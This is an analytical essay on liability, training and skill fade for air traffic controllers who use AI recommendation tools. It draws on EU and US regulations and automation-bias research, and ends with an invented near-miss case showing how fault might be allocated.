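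One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes. Elish drew attention to how automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, which they suddenly had to do.

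In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal overturned an earlier acquittal and convicted Air France and Airbus of negligent homicide over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It fined each company €225,000 and held the two solely responsible, according to DPA's *Air France, Airbus found guilty over 2009 Rio-Paris flight crash* (2026). So a court can hold companies responsible instead of the people at the controls, although here it took almost 17 years. The pilots had died in the crash, just as Nielsen had died before the Überlingen trial. Courts have been more willing to convict the individual when the controller is alive to be prosecuted, as in the Swiss cases over Napf and the fighter jet.

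Elish's argument rests on case studies, so it cannot show how often this happens. It also does not prove that any particular operator was blameless. The crew near Cali had limited knowledge of how the database worked, but they did not need that knowledge to stop descending. The concept is most useful as a warning to investigators to find out what the controller could have changed before they assign a share of the fault.

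### Responsibility according to control and knowledge

In its 2026 report, IFATCA proposes that designers, manufacturers, regulators, service providers and operators share responsibility "in a way that reflects actual control and knowledge". It also wants lawmakers to recognise that humans and AI make some decisions jointly.

| | What they control | What they can be expected to know |
|---|---|---|
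| Manufacturer | Design, training data, warnings, updates | Test results and error reports from all customers |
| Regulator | Approval and its conditions | The evidence submitted for approval |
| Service provider | Purchase, procedures, staffing, training | Its own records of recommendations and their results |
| Controller | Whether to issue the instruction | The current traffic, radio calls, and what training and experience have taught |

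This adds the controller's knowledge as a factor to IFATCA's older policy, which refers only to the level of automation and the controller's ability to intervene. The addition is an improvement because a controller may be able to reject a recommendation but have no way of knowing it is wrong. It also fits existing law quite well, since foreseeability depends on knowledge and a court can hardly call someone careless for failing to control what they could not control. IFATCA similarly holds that controllers should not be accountable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check, and most courts would probably agree.

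The two criteria, knowledge and control, can conflict. A controller may have learned from experience that a tool misjudges heavy aircraft, while the manager who could switch it off has never heard of the problem. A sensible court would ask whether the controller reported the problem and whether the manager had made it easy to report. Courts would also find it difficult to assign a share of fault to the regulator, because in the United States the discretionary function exception would often cover the decision to approve a tool.

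### Why some responsibility should stay with the controller

Relieving controllers of all responsibility, on the ground that the manufacturer and the service provider have more control and knowledge, could deprive victims of compensation. An employer is vicariously liable only if its employee committed a wrong. In the United States, the controller's negligence may be a family's only basis for claiming compensation from the government. If the law declared that accepting a recommendation is never negligent, the family could claim only from the manufacturer, which might be bankrupt or have a good defence.

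Excusing every controller would also remove a reason for service providers to be careful. Because they pay for their controllers' negligence, they gain from giving controllers enough time, clear displays and good training. Liability is an imperfect incentive. Hochman (2016), in *Failsafe?*, a thesis on automation and aviation law, finds that the industry's motivation to fix problems with automation remained low despite the threat of catastrophic litigation. But that is a reason to put more pressure on manufacturers and service providers, and excusing every controller would reduce the pressure on service providers.

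The controller also has some actual control, though often not much. In the example of the heavy aircraft, the manufacturer hid a weakness and the service provider ignored two warnings, so together they deserve most of the blame. But if the slow rate of climb had been on the label for a minute and the controller had nothing urgent to do, the controller could have prevented the collision by reading one number. A court might reasonably assign 10 or 20 per cent of the fault to that omission, and the service provider would pay that share. If the number appeared only five seconds before the controller had to act, the controller's share should probably be zero.

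None of this requires a criminal conviction. A civil court can find that a controller fell somewhat below the standard of care, so that a family is compensated, while the prosecutor and the employer take no action against the controller. This is harder in countries such as Switzerland, where ordinary negligence is enough for a conviction. Avoiding punishment also doesn't spare controllers the emotional effects of an accident, which IFATCA observes will be the same even if the programmers turn out to be its source.

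## What training a controller needs before using the tool

A service provider can hardly blame its controllers for not allowing for a tool's weaknesses if it never explained those weaknesses. No regulator appears to have set out what a controller must know about an AI tool before using it, so service providers have to work it out from general training rules, draft guidance and experiments on how people learn to catch a machine's mistakes.

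### The European rules at the end of 2026

| | Training | Explanation | Responsibility | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU controller licensing rules | Training before work in a changed environment, if the safety assessment calls for it | Nothing specific to AI | Controllers must stop if they doubt that they can work safely | Binding, with stricter testing from 2029 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support AI literacy | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Binding, but weaker since July 2026 |
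| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing directly, but users must be able to understand the system's limits | Output that users can interpret | Users must be able to override | Reaches aviation only through future aviation rules |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 and Concept Paper Issue 3 | Part of a "workable human role" | Limits, assumptions and outputs, in suitable detail | A clear human role | Proposals |

### Controller licensing

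The main binding text is *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015). It requires each service provider to have a "unit competence scheme", which describes how the provider keeps its qualified controllers competent. A national authority must approve the scheme. Qualified controllers receive refresher training to maintain their existing skills, including those for emergencies, and conversion training to prepare for a change in their working environment, such as a new tool. They must complete conversion training before they work under the new conditions.

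This duty has a gap, because conversion training is compulsory only if the provider concludes in its safety assessment that controllers need it. A provider could treat an AI tool as a small addition to the display and send controllers a notice instead of training them. After an accident, the safety assessment would then be important evidence. If it showed that the provider relied on controllers to catch unsafe climbs but decided they needed no training, a lawyer would ask how they were supposed to know what to look for.

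*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2143* (2025), a European Commission amendment, requires both a theory examination and a practical assessment after conversion training. The older wording lets a provider choose between them. The scheme must also include a procedure for controllers who fail, with a right of appeal, and must identify the training records the provider keeps. None of the scheme's 16 compulsory elements mentions AI.

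Most of the amendment applies from 1 January 2029. Europalov's *Flygelederforordningen 2015* (2026) reports that in July 2026 representatives of the member states approved a correction to the dates of certain provisions. In November, Halldale's *Regulators Prepare for Controller Training Rule Changes* still gave the 2029 date for the main change. The amendment does not apply in Britain, which kept the 2015 regulation when it left the EU.

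The amendment also introduces competency-based training, in which trainers judge what controllers do rather than how many hours they attended. Each criterion specifies an observable behaviour, the conditions, and the standard to reach. IFATCA points out that ICAO's competency framework for controllers already includes detecting degraded equipment. That does not quite cover an AI tool, which can give a wrong recommendation while all the equipment is working normally. A provider could write its own criterion requiring the controller to compare the assumed rate of climb with the aircraft's label before accepting a recommendation. The controller would have to do this in at least nine cases out of ten, with ten aircraft on the frequency and no warning of the test.

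Controllers themselves must not work if they doubt that they can do so safely, and must tell the service provider immediately. A claimant's lawyer could use this rule against a controller who told colleagues "I have no idea how this thing works" and kept accepting the climbs it recommended. But the rule also gives a poorly trained controller a lawful reason to refuse to work with the tool. The amendment requires providers to have objective and non-discriminatory procedures for such notices.

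### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to organisations that use AI systems in their work, so it probably covers service providers. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's regulation *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, which now requires them only to take measures to support developing that literacy. The amendment entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

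A short online course about AI in general may well satisfy the new wording of Article 4. The change makes it harder for a claimant to prove a breach of that article, but it does not lower the standard of care in negligence. A court can still find that a reasonable service provider would have taught more.

Article 14, on human oversight, would be more useful to controllers. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override it. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

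Neither article seems to apply directly to a tool that recommends climbs to a controller. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes road traffic but not air traffic, and Article 108 deals with aviation separately. It amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI "safety components". Those requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2, which contains Article 14 but not Article 26. The Commission must therefore take into account the duty to design tools that people can oversee, but not the duty to train those people. This gap matters less if aviation's own rules require the training, which is one reason to watch what EASA proposes.

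The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". Whether a system has a safety function now depends on the developer's intended purpose, and systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or efficiency do not count. A tool that predicts congestion would probably fall outside the definition. A tool that proposes how to separate two aircraft should fall inside it, since separation exists to prevent collisions, but a manufacturer might still market it as a way to save fuel and reduce workload. A service provider should read the manufacturer's description of the tool's purpose before buying, because it may determine how much evidence and explanation the manufacturer has to supply.

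### EASA's proposals

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that it describes as a set of detailed specifications responding to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. The notice covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal is due to apply the general standards to individual fields of aviation. Detailed requirements for controllers' training are more likely to appear in that proposal, if at all.

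EASA followed with Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the agency's guidance to more AI techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to Level 3 systems, which may operate with no human user present (EASA, 2026). Neither document binds service providers yet, but a claimant could cite them as evidence of what the industry knew about the risks, especially against a provider that took part in the consultation.

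In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA treats training as part of a workable human role, along with responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask whether people can realistically perform the role that a tool's designers expect of them, in both normal and abnormal operations. If a tool leaves the controller too little time for a proper check, the role is unrealistic, and training cannot enable the controller to meet a standard of care that requires that check.

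EASA expects explanations to take account of relevance, validity, level of detail and timing, according to Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*. Some decisions need to be explained beforehand so that a person can intervene, while others can be explained later. For example, a controller needs to know the rate of climb the tool has assumed before accepting a climb, but can learn in a monthly briefing why the tool prefers right turns.

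According to IFATCA, EASA's earlier guidance, Issue 2 of the Concept Paper, calls for some systems to be able to act on a user's rejection of a proposal and to detect poor decisions by the user in urgent situations. A controller using such a tool also needs to learn what happens after a rejection. If the tool normally offers a second solution within five seconds, the controller may wait for it and lose those seconds when none comes.

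### The position in the United States

The FAA's order on controller training, JO 3120.4, provides for supplemental training when equipment or procedures change. In July, the US Department of Transportation (2026) adopted a policy on AI use that covers all its staff and components, including the FAA. White House guidance from April 2025 requires federal agencies to train and assess people who operate "high-impact" AI. The FAA does not appear to have published a syllabus for SMART, its congestion planning tool, or a list of what controllers must know about AI recommendations in general.

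In an American lawsuit, the wording of these orders can affect whether the discretionary function exception protects the government. If an order only encourages training, the government can argue that the amount of training was a policy choice, which the exception covers. If an order requires a facility to train controllers before a tool enters service, the facility had no choice to make, and the exception should not apply.

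### How much machine learning should controllers learn?

Baumgartner and Malakis asked whether controllers need to understand concepts such as overfitting, but left the question open. IFATCA's position is not entirely consistent. It wants controllers to be able to understand a tool's recommendations and the algorithms behind them. It also reports that controllers do not want training in how to program the machine, yet in 2024 it adopted a policy that they should be "thoroughly trained and introduced to the new concepts", including machine learning algorithms.

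The best argument for teaching some theory comes from radar. IFATCA notes that controllers learn the principles of radar and data processing, although nobody expects them to build a radar. Some of that theory helps them at work. A controller who knows that the altitude on the screen comes from the aircraft's own equipment has more reason to ask the pilot to confirm an odd figure than one who thinks the radar measured it.

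Machine learning theory should be included only if it passes the same test, which is whether knowing it would change which recommendations a controller checks, or how. Hyper-parameter selection (choosing settings for the training procedure) fails because a controller who understands it will treat a recommended climb exactly as one who doesn't. The idea that a learned tool is less dependable in situations unlike its training data passes because it gives the controller a reason to be careful when, for example, a military exercise closes half the sector.

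Overfitting is a borderline case for controller training. A model overfits when it adapts too closely to its training examples, including their accidental features, and does worse on new ones. For example, a tool might have learned from last summer's traffic that aircraft from a certain airport always turn north, and recommend climbs that rely on that turn. Those climbs may be unsafe after the airport changes its departure routes. Controllers need to know to check such climbs closely for the first weeks after a route change, but they can manage without the term. The engineers who select and monitor the tool need the term and the mathematics because they have to detect the problem before it reaches a controller.

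A little theory can also do harm if it makes people overconfident. In *Training Challenges in Human*, on training pilots to work with AI, Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) argue that knowing more about a system does not by itself clear up confusion about what it is doing. They recommend practising with AI that behaves ambiguously, in scenarios without clear right or wrong answers, and learning to express doubts aloud. Their study is qualitative and did not measure whether such training works. Controllers could certainly use practice in stating doubts, but a course of only ambiguous cases would be a poor basis for a standard of care, because nobody could tell afterwards whether a controller had learned to reject an unsafe climb.

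### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Experiments show more clearly how to train people than what to teach them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008, *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*) trained 24 people to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could verify each diagnosis by looking up other readings. During training, one group was only told that the aid could fail, while the other also experienced wrong diagnoses. In the test, the second group checked significantly more of the information needed to verify the aid.

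Both groups still checked too little. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, about a fifth of the participants followed it, and they had been checking especially little. The experiment showed that exposure to failures makes people check more, which could plausibly keep them from following wrong advice, but too few participants made that error to establish this.

The kind of failure trainees experience also matters. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of Automation Failures in Training*, trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. For one group the automated aid worked perfectly, for another it sometimes misdiagnosed faults, and for the third it sometimes missed them. In a test session a week later, all three groups encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.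 They had learned that the aid could miss faults, but apparently not that its diagnoses could be wrong. The groups had different levels of trust after training, but these differences disappeared during the test session.

This suggests that practising with a conflict alert that fails to sound prepares controllers poorly for a tool that recommends an unsafe climb. They need to see the tool recommend unsafe climbs in training, and probably again later, because the effect of the training may not last.

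Even a controller who checks can miss the error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some fail to check all the relevant information, some see the contradictory information but discount it, and others look at it without taking it in. An instruction to "always check the label" addresses only the first problem. For the other two, controllers need to practise stating what the label shows and what it implies, for example "one thousand a minute, so level with the crossing traffic in three minutes".

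One older study is more favourable to plain instruction. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone and in pairs on simulated flying tasks. Training that explained automation bias and the errors it causes reduced how often participants followed wrong directives, but not how often they overlooked events that the automation had failed to announce. Instruction can therefore help people avoid following a wrong recommendation, although these participants did not have months of reliable advice between the training and the test.

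Training scenarios also have to be hard to predict. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they had practised many times. The pilots responded well when each emergency came as it had in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when it came unexpectedly. If a controllers' course always puts the unsafe climb in the last ten minutes of the afternoon, controllers will learn to watch for it only then.

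Most participants in these experiments were not professionals, and none of the experiments involved controllers using a machine-learned tool. The results agree well enough to guide the design of a training course, but a service provider would have to measure how much its own training improves detection of wrong recommendations.

### When exposure to failures goes too far

Simulator sessions have to include unsafe recommendations far more often than they occur in real work. At the rate assumed earlier, four in a year's 8,000 recommendations, a realistic session would usually contain none, so a course might plant four among 60. Controllers could come away trusting the tool too little and reject good advice.

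Suppose the course raises the share of unsafe recommendations that a controller catches from 50 to 70 per cent. If the controller receives four unsafe recommendations a year, the course prevents an average of 0.8 unsafe instructions a year. Suppose it also makes the controller reject 5 per cent of the good recommendations, about 400 a year, and use their own solutions instead. The course then does more good than harm only if fewer than one in 500 of those solutions is unsafe. At one in 1,000, they add 0.4 unsafe instructions a year, and at one in 250 they add 1.6.

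A service provider can limit general distrust of the tool by telling controllers its real error rate and showing them which recommendations are reliable and which are not. The aim is for controllers to reject more of the recommended climbs for heavy aircraft while still accepting routine turns. A controller who learns only a vague distrust of the AI will check every recommendation superficially, including those that need careful checking.

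### A syllabus

A syllabus should start from the decisions the controller has to make. IFATCA's guidance on designing tools, *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems*, includes a step for identifying which of the controller's competencies a new tool affects, followed by an analysis of the thinking the task requires. That order is sensible because an instructor who starts from the manufacturer's manual tends to teach the tool's menus. The table shows, with invented details, how a service provider might fill in seven topics for the tool that assumes every aircraft climbs at the typical rate for its type.

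| Topic | What the controller should know |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It proposes solutions to conflicts 3 to 15 minutes ahead. It is unsuitable for anything more urgent. |
| Inputs | Radar tracks, flight plans, typical performance for each aircraft type, and a wind forecast that changes every six hours |
| Blind spots | Actual weight, thunderstorms, and anything a pilot says on the radio |
| Known failures | Seven of last year's nine unsafe recommendations were climbs by heavy long-haul aircraft. |
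| Signs of failure | The label shows a slower climb than the tool assumes, or a "D" marks the use of default data. |
| What to do in doubt | Ask whether the aircraft can reach the required altitude in time. If there is no time to ask, keep it at its present safe level. |
| Practice without the tool | Resolve similar conflicts by hand, at normal traffic levels |

The row on what to do in doubt deserves more attention than it usually gets. A controller who knows that a climb may be unsafe, but has no quick alternative, may accept it anyway. The fallback procedure has to be short enough to use and safe in itself. For example, keeping the aircraft at its present level is unsafe if another aircraft is about to cross that level.

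To complete the rows on blind spots and known failures, the service provider needs information that perhaps only the manufacturer has. The purchase contract should require the manufacturer to supply test results and other customers' error reports. EASA suggests that authorities ask what a system should not be used for, and a buyer can ask the same. If the manufacturer cannot answer, the provider has nothing to teach under "blind spots" and should be slow to blame controllers for not knowing them.

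Controllers should help write the syllabus. IFATCA wants them to define the training requirements before a tool enters service. Controllers who worked with the tool in trials will have noticed things that developers did not think worth mentioning, for example that it tends to propose climbs just before the sector hands the aircraft over.

### Testing a mental model by asking for predictions

A controller can recite the seven topics and still misunderstand how the tool behaves. A better test is to show the controller a traffic situation and ask what the tool will recommend, whether that recommendation will be safe, and why. Researchers use a similar method, called forward simulation, to test whether an explanation has helped people understand a model.

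Pairs of situations are especially useful for finding out what a controller believes about the tool, because they don't give the answer away as a direct question would. In the first situation of one pair, a lightly loaded airliner at 30,000 feet has to cross above another aircraft. The second is the same, except that the airliner is close to its maximum weight. The examiner asks whether the tool's recommendation will change. It won't, because the tool ignores weight. A controller who expects a lower altitude or a turn for the heavier aircraft wrongly believes that the tool takes weight into account.

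The examiner should get the correct answers by running each situation through the version of the software that controllers will use, because the manual may be out of date and the instructor may share the controllers' misconception.

On a test of 12 questions with two possible answers each, someone who guesses has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 10 right. A controller who can predict the tool correctly nine times out of ten has about an 89 per cent chance. A pass mark of 10 would fail nearly everyone who guesses, but also about one in nine of these controllers, so anyone who fails should get a second attempt with new situations.

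A controller could pass the test with 10 out of 12 but get both questions about heavy aircraft wrong, and so not know the tool's most dangerous weakness. The provider should therefore decide in advance which questions every controller has to answer correctly, and go over each wrong answer with the controller before they use the tool.

A written test in which controllers predict what the tool will do shows only that they understand it when they have time to think. The simulator has to test whether they use this understanding with ten aircraft on the frequency. If most controllers pass the written test but miss the wrong climb recommendations planted in the simulator, more lectures will not help, and the provider has to change the display, the time available or the amount of traffic.

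### When a software update calls for retraining

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that people working with an AI system can do worse after an update makes it more accurate, if the new version makes errors in cases the old one got right. They have learned when to distrust the old version, and they apply that knowledge to the new one.

An update can reduce the number of unsafe recommendations a tool makes but increase the number that reach an aircraft, if controllers haven't learned to expect the new errors. Suppose a tool gives 10 unsafe recommendations in 20,000, all of them climbs by heavy aircraft. Controllers know about this problem and catch eight, so two reach an aircraft. The new version gives only four, but these are turns in strong winds, which no controller has learned to expect. If controllers catch only one of them, three reach an aircraft.

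The size of an update is a poor guide to whether controllers need training. A new screen layout may take a lot of programming but leave every recommendation unchanged. Training the tool on just one more week of data, however, may change the situations in which it makes errors. The provider can run the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic and compare the results. It can also check whether the correct answers to the prediction test differ between the two versions. If any do, controllers' current beliefs about the tool are wrong in at least one respect.

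If a new version of the tool keeps all the same recommendations and warnings, a notice should be enough. If it removes a known weakness, controllers need a briefing, or they will keep rejecting good climbs. If it adds a weakness or drops a familiar warning, they should practise with examples in the simulator before using it. IFATCA's policy also calls for adequate training before new or modified equipment is introduced.

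This causes problems when tools change often. If a manufacturer retrains its model every month and the provider needs six weeks to train 200 controllers in a simulator, controllers will always be using a version they have not practised with. The provider has to ask for fewer updates, or hold them back and release them together. An urgent safety correction may be worth installing at once, but the provider should then warn controllers what has changed and should not expect them to know what they have had no chance to learn.

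### Skill fade

Checking a recommendation uses the same skill as finding a solution without the tool. A controller who has not resolved a conflict without it for a year may be slower to see what is wrong with the tool's solution and to think of another. This gradual loss of ability through lack of practice is called skill fade.

Research on pilots suggests that thinking skills fade faster than manual ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising failed instruments. A controller's work consists almost entirely of thinking tasks like these.

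There is also some evidence that using AI can erode skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4 per cent of the time before they started using it and 22.4 per cent of the time after only a few months of use. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill, such as a change in the mix of patients, may explain part of the fall.

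IFATCA wants controllers to attend a refresher course at least once a year. A year seems a long gap between sessions of practice without an AI tool. The European Commission's amended rules allow a controller to go no more than 90 days without working under a unit endorsement, the part of the licence that covers a particular unit or position. A provider could sensibly apply the same limit to resolving conflicts without the tool. Some of this practice has to take place in a simulator at normal traffic levels, because switching the tool off during a quiet night shift shows little about how a controller would manage without it in normal traffic.

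IFATCA also argues that if the provider does not offer such training and skills decline, it should reduce traffic to the level controllers can still handle whenever the system fails. That is a fair condition for holding controllers responsible. A provider that raises a sector's capacity from 12 aircraft to 16 because of the tool, but never lets controllers practise handling 16 without it, should not expect them to cope when they override the tool at peak traffic.

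IFATCA's policy and the EU amendment differ on what should happen when a controller does badly in a refresher course. IFATCA's policy is that the course should not affect the controller's authorisation to work. Controllers are more likely to admit that they don't understand a tool if they cannot lose their job for it. The EU amendment, however, requires a process for assessing what controllers review in refresher training and for dealing with failure. Providers can partly reconcile the two by keeping practice sessions free of consequences and holding the formal assessment separately.

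### Training records as a duty

The amended EU rules call for training records. For an AI tool, these should contain the software version, the training material, the controller's answers, which planted errors the controller caught or missed, and what the trainers did about any mistakes. The provider should also keep records of the tests it used to decide whether the course worked.

Such records can help either side. If the course did not cover heavy aircraft, the record supports a controller who accepted an unsafe climb, because conduct is judged against training under the just culture principle. If the controller correctly predicted in March that the tool would recommend an unsafe climb for a heavy aircraft, then accepted one in April while the label showed the slow rate, the record is strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable to that controller.

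The employer runs a similar risk. A record that all 60 controllers in a unit learned about the weakness and passed the test helps to show that the provider took reasonable care, but the claimant's best document may be a record that the provider put the tool into service the day after finding that 18 of them still believed it took weight into account. Skipping the tests is also risky, because a court can hold a provider negligent for failing to find out what its controllers understood. From 2029, a European provider that skips them will also be in breach of its licensing obligations.

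Controllers should be able to see and correct their own training records. In the EU, data protection law gives them a general right of access. A controller who remembers the instructor saying that the tool used the aircraft's actual weight should be able to put that in writing while colleagues from the same course can still confirm it.

### A slide that shifts the blame

In the simplest training, controllers read a slide that lists the tool's limits, then sign for it. The slide may be accurate, and it is better than telling them nothing, but it has a large legal effect even though it may change little in the control room.

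Suppose the tool recommends the same unsafe climb to 100 controllers, and nothing on the screen shows that the aircraft is heavy. Without a training slide warning that the tool may misjudge heavy aircraft, 40 reject the climb, perhaps because they prefer another solution anyway. With the slide, 45 reject it. The other 55 still accept it, but each has now signed a statement acknowledging this limitation. Without the slide, they would probably not have been negligent. Now the service provider and the manufacturer can argue that these controllers were warned, although most of them had no practical way to use the warning.

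A controller's lawyer should ask whether the slide gave controllers a practical precaution, such as asking the pilot for the rate of climb before a close crossing, or only told them to stay generally alert to dozens of flights a day. If the display could have shown the assumed rate beside the actual one, the manufacturer also has to explain why it chose a warning instead. American product liability law generally does not accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design.

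The provider can test the slide before relying on it. It can give half the unit's controllers the slide and the other half the slide plus an hour of practice with unsafe climbs, then plant the same error in both groups' next simulator session. If 9 of 20 controllers catch the error after the slide alone and 16 of 20 catch it after the slide and practice, the provider knows which training to use, and would find it hard to justify blaming a controller who had received only the slide.

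## A worked case: a wrong descent recommendation

In this invented case, two airliners, A and B, are on crossing tracks at 35,000 feet and will pass only 3 nautical miles apart in about a minute and a half. An AI tool recommends that A descend to 33,000 feet. A third airliner, C, is climbing below them. It is still talking to the controller of the neighbouring sector, who has just raised C's clearance from 32,000 feet to 35,000.

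The message with the new clearance is late, so the tool predicts that C will stop at 32,000 feet, safely below A. C's label on the screen shows its true altitude, but also the old clearance. The controller, who is handling 12 aircraft, has 40 seconds to accept the recommendation and accepts it in 6.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The recommendation appears. C is about 14 nautical miles from A and climbing through 30,400 feet. |
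| 6 | The controller accepts. |
| 8 | The controller tells A to descend, and the pilot reads the instruction back. |
| 18 | A starts to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. C is climbing at the same rate. |
| 40 | The last moment at which accepting the descent would have kept A clear of B |
| 64 | C climbs through 32,000 feet, where its label shows that it should stop. |
| 73 | The conflict alert appears. |
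| 81 | A and C lose separation, 4.3 nautical miles and just under 1,000 feet apart. |
| 83 | The controller tells A to turn. |
| 86 | TCAS orders A to climb and C to descend. |
| 94 | The aircraft are 2.8 nautical miles and about 400 feet apart. A's crew has pulled up sharply, and a passenger in a lavatory has fallen and broken an ankle. |

The vertical distance then grows, and the aircraft pass each other safely.

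These timings are realistic. Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010), in *PASS Final report*, analysed 180 European occurrences, most of them relatively serious. On average, controllers gave their first instruction about 10 seconds after a conflict alert, and pilots began to manoeuvre about 10 seconds after that. En route, the alert came an average of 26 seconds before the loss of separation, which left about 6 seconds after the manoeuvre began. In the invented case, the alert comes only 8 seconds before the loss of separation, because the alert software also relies on C's old clearance. According to Eurocontrol's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a resolution advisory typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. In the invented case, it comes about 32 seconds before.

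Similar incidents have happened without AI. At Brussels in 2018, a controller turned an airliner to resolve a perceived conflict with one aircraft and brought it into conflict with another. The airliner and the second aircraft came within 400 feet vertically and 1.36 nautical miles horizontally of each other, according to SKYbrary's *Accident and Serious Incident Reports*.

### The proceedings and the injury

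Safety investigators and the employer will look into the occurrence. A prosecutor may act if the country punishes ordinary negligence, and the injury makes a charge more likely. The passenger will probably claim from the airline first, because on most international flights the Montreal Convention makes airlines pay for injuries in accidents on board, up to a limit, without proof of fault. The airline can then try to recover the money from the service provider and the manufacturer.

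The service provider might reply, correctly, that resolution advisories injure people even when controllers do nothing wrong. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *Accident in the airspace over Östergötland on 18 June 2025* (2026) describes a cabin crew member who broke a foot when a Boeing 737 followed an advisory caused by two fast-climbing fighter jets. The controller had provided twice the required vertical separation, and the jets never came within 3,400 feet of the airliner vertically.

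In the invented case, by contrast, the danger was real. If nobody had reacted, C would have climbed through A's altitude with the aircraft about 1.6 nautical miles apart. Under the international definition that Eurocontrol cites, an advisory at these altitudes is a "nuisance" unless the aircraft would otherwise have come within both 2 nautical miles and 750 feet of each other. The advisory here was therefore necessary. The injury was also foreseeable, at least under the reasoning of Japan's Supreme Court about the 2001 near miss.

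The crew may share the fault. Pilots should respond to an advisory within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of about 1.25 g. When a United Airlines Boeing 757 followed an advisory over California in 2024, the acceleration reached 2.3 g, and two passengers who had been using the lavatories suffered fractures. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists the crew's abrupt pitch input as the probable cause. If A's flight recorder shows a similar response, the service provider and the manufacturer will argue that the airline should bear part of the cost.

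The controller responded to the alert at about average speed. In Aveneau and colleagues' data, controllers did not react to about one alert in seven. The dispute will therefore be about the first 40 seconds, and its outcome depends on what the controller knew and could see. The table gives the likely findings in three versions of the case.

| | Taught, and marked on the display | Never taught | One slide, then 400 correct recommendations |
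|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety investigation** | The controller missed a warning | The provider and manufacturer left a weakness unexplained | The training was too weak to change what controllers did |
| **Employer** | Retraining, and discipline only for knowingly ignoring the mark | No action against the controller | Better training for the whole unit |
| **Criminal court, ordinary negligence** | Conviction quite possible | Probably no conviction | Uncertain, but acquittal more likely |
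| **Criminal court, gross negligence** | Probably no conviction | No conviction | No conviction |
| **Civil court** | Controller negligent, so the provider pays, probably with a contribution from the manufacturer | Controller not negligent, but the provider or manufacturer may be | Controller probably not negligent, but the provider may well be |

### Taught, and marked on the display

In this version, the link to the neighbouring sector normally confirms each clearance every few seconds. When the confirmations stop, an amber mark appears beside the clearance on the aircraft's label and beside any recommendation that depends on it. The controllers have practised with the mark in the simulator and learned to phone the neighbouring sector before using a marked clearance, or to choose a solution that does not depend on it.

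The mark was there for all six seconds, and the controller accepted anyway. A reasonable controller with this training would have noticed the mark or made time to look for it, since 34 seconds remained. A phone call would have revealed C's new clearance. The controller was therefore probably negligent, and the negligence caused the loss of separation.

The controller was probably not grossly negligent. Missing a small mark while handling 12 aircraft is a lapse, well short of ignoring an obvious danger. If the recording had captured the controller saying "it's amber again, never mind", the case would be much more serious, and just culture might no longer protect the controller.

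The manufacturer may also be partly at fault. Its software could detect that C's clearance was unconfirmed, but still recommended a descent that depended on it. The manufacturer could have made the tool withhold that recommendation or propose a turn instead. In the Cali case, the jury assigned a quarter of the fault to the suppliers even though a pilot had skipped a compulsory check, so a contribution from this manufacturer is plausible.

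The finding of negligence could be reversed if the mark was no longer a useful warning. If a faulty link had put it on a third of all labels every day for a month, and supervisors knew that controllers had stopped phoning about it, the fault would lie mainly with management. The finding would also fail if the mark appeared only at second 7. Only a recording of the screen can show when it appeared, and service providers do not keep every recording for long. In the Swedish case, investigators learned of the accident nearly eight weeks later, when the service provider no longer had the audio recordings. They could replay the controller's display, but had to get the radio calls from the fighter jets' recorders.

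### Never taught

Now suppose there is no mark, and nobody has told the controllers that clearances from the neighbouring sector can arrive late. The claimant's lawyer will still point out that the controller used only 6 of the 40 seconds.

The best answer to this is that C did not climb above its displayed clearance until second 64. A controller who had studied the screen for the full 40 seconds would have seen an aircraft climbing normally towards 32,000 feet, and A's new level of 33,000 feet would have looked safe. Even if six seconds was too short for a proper check, a longer look at the same screen would have changed nothing. The claimant would therefore have difficulty proving causation as well as breach.

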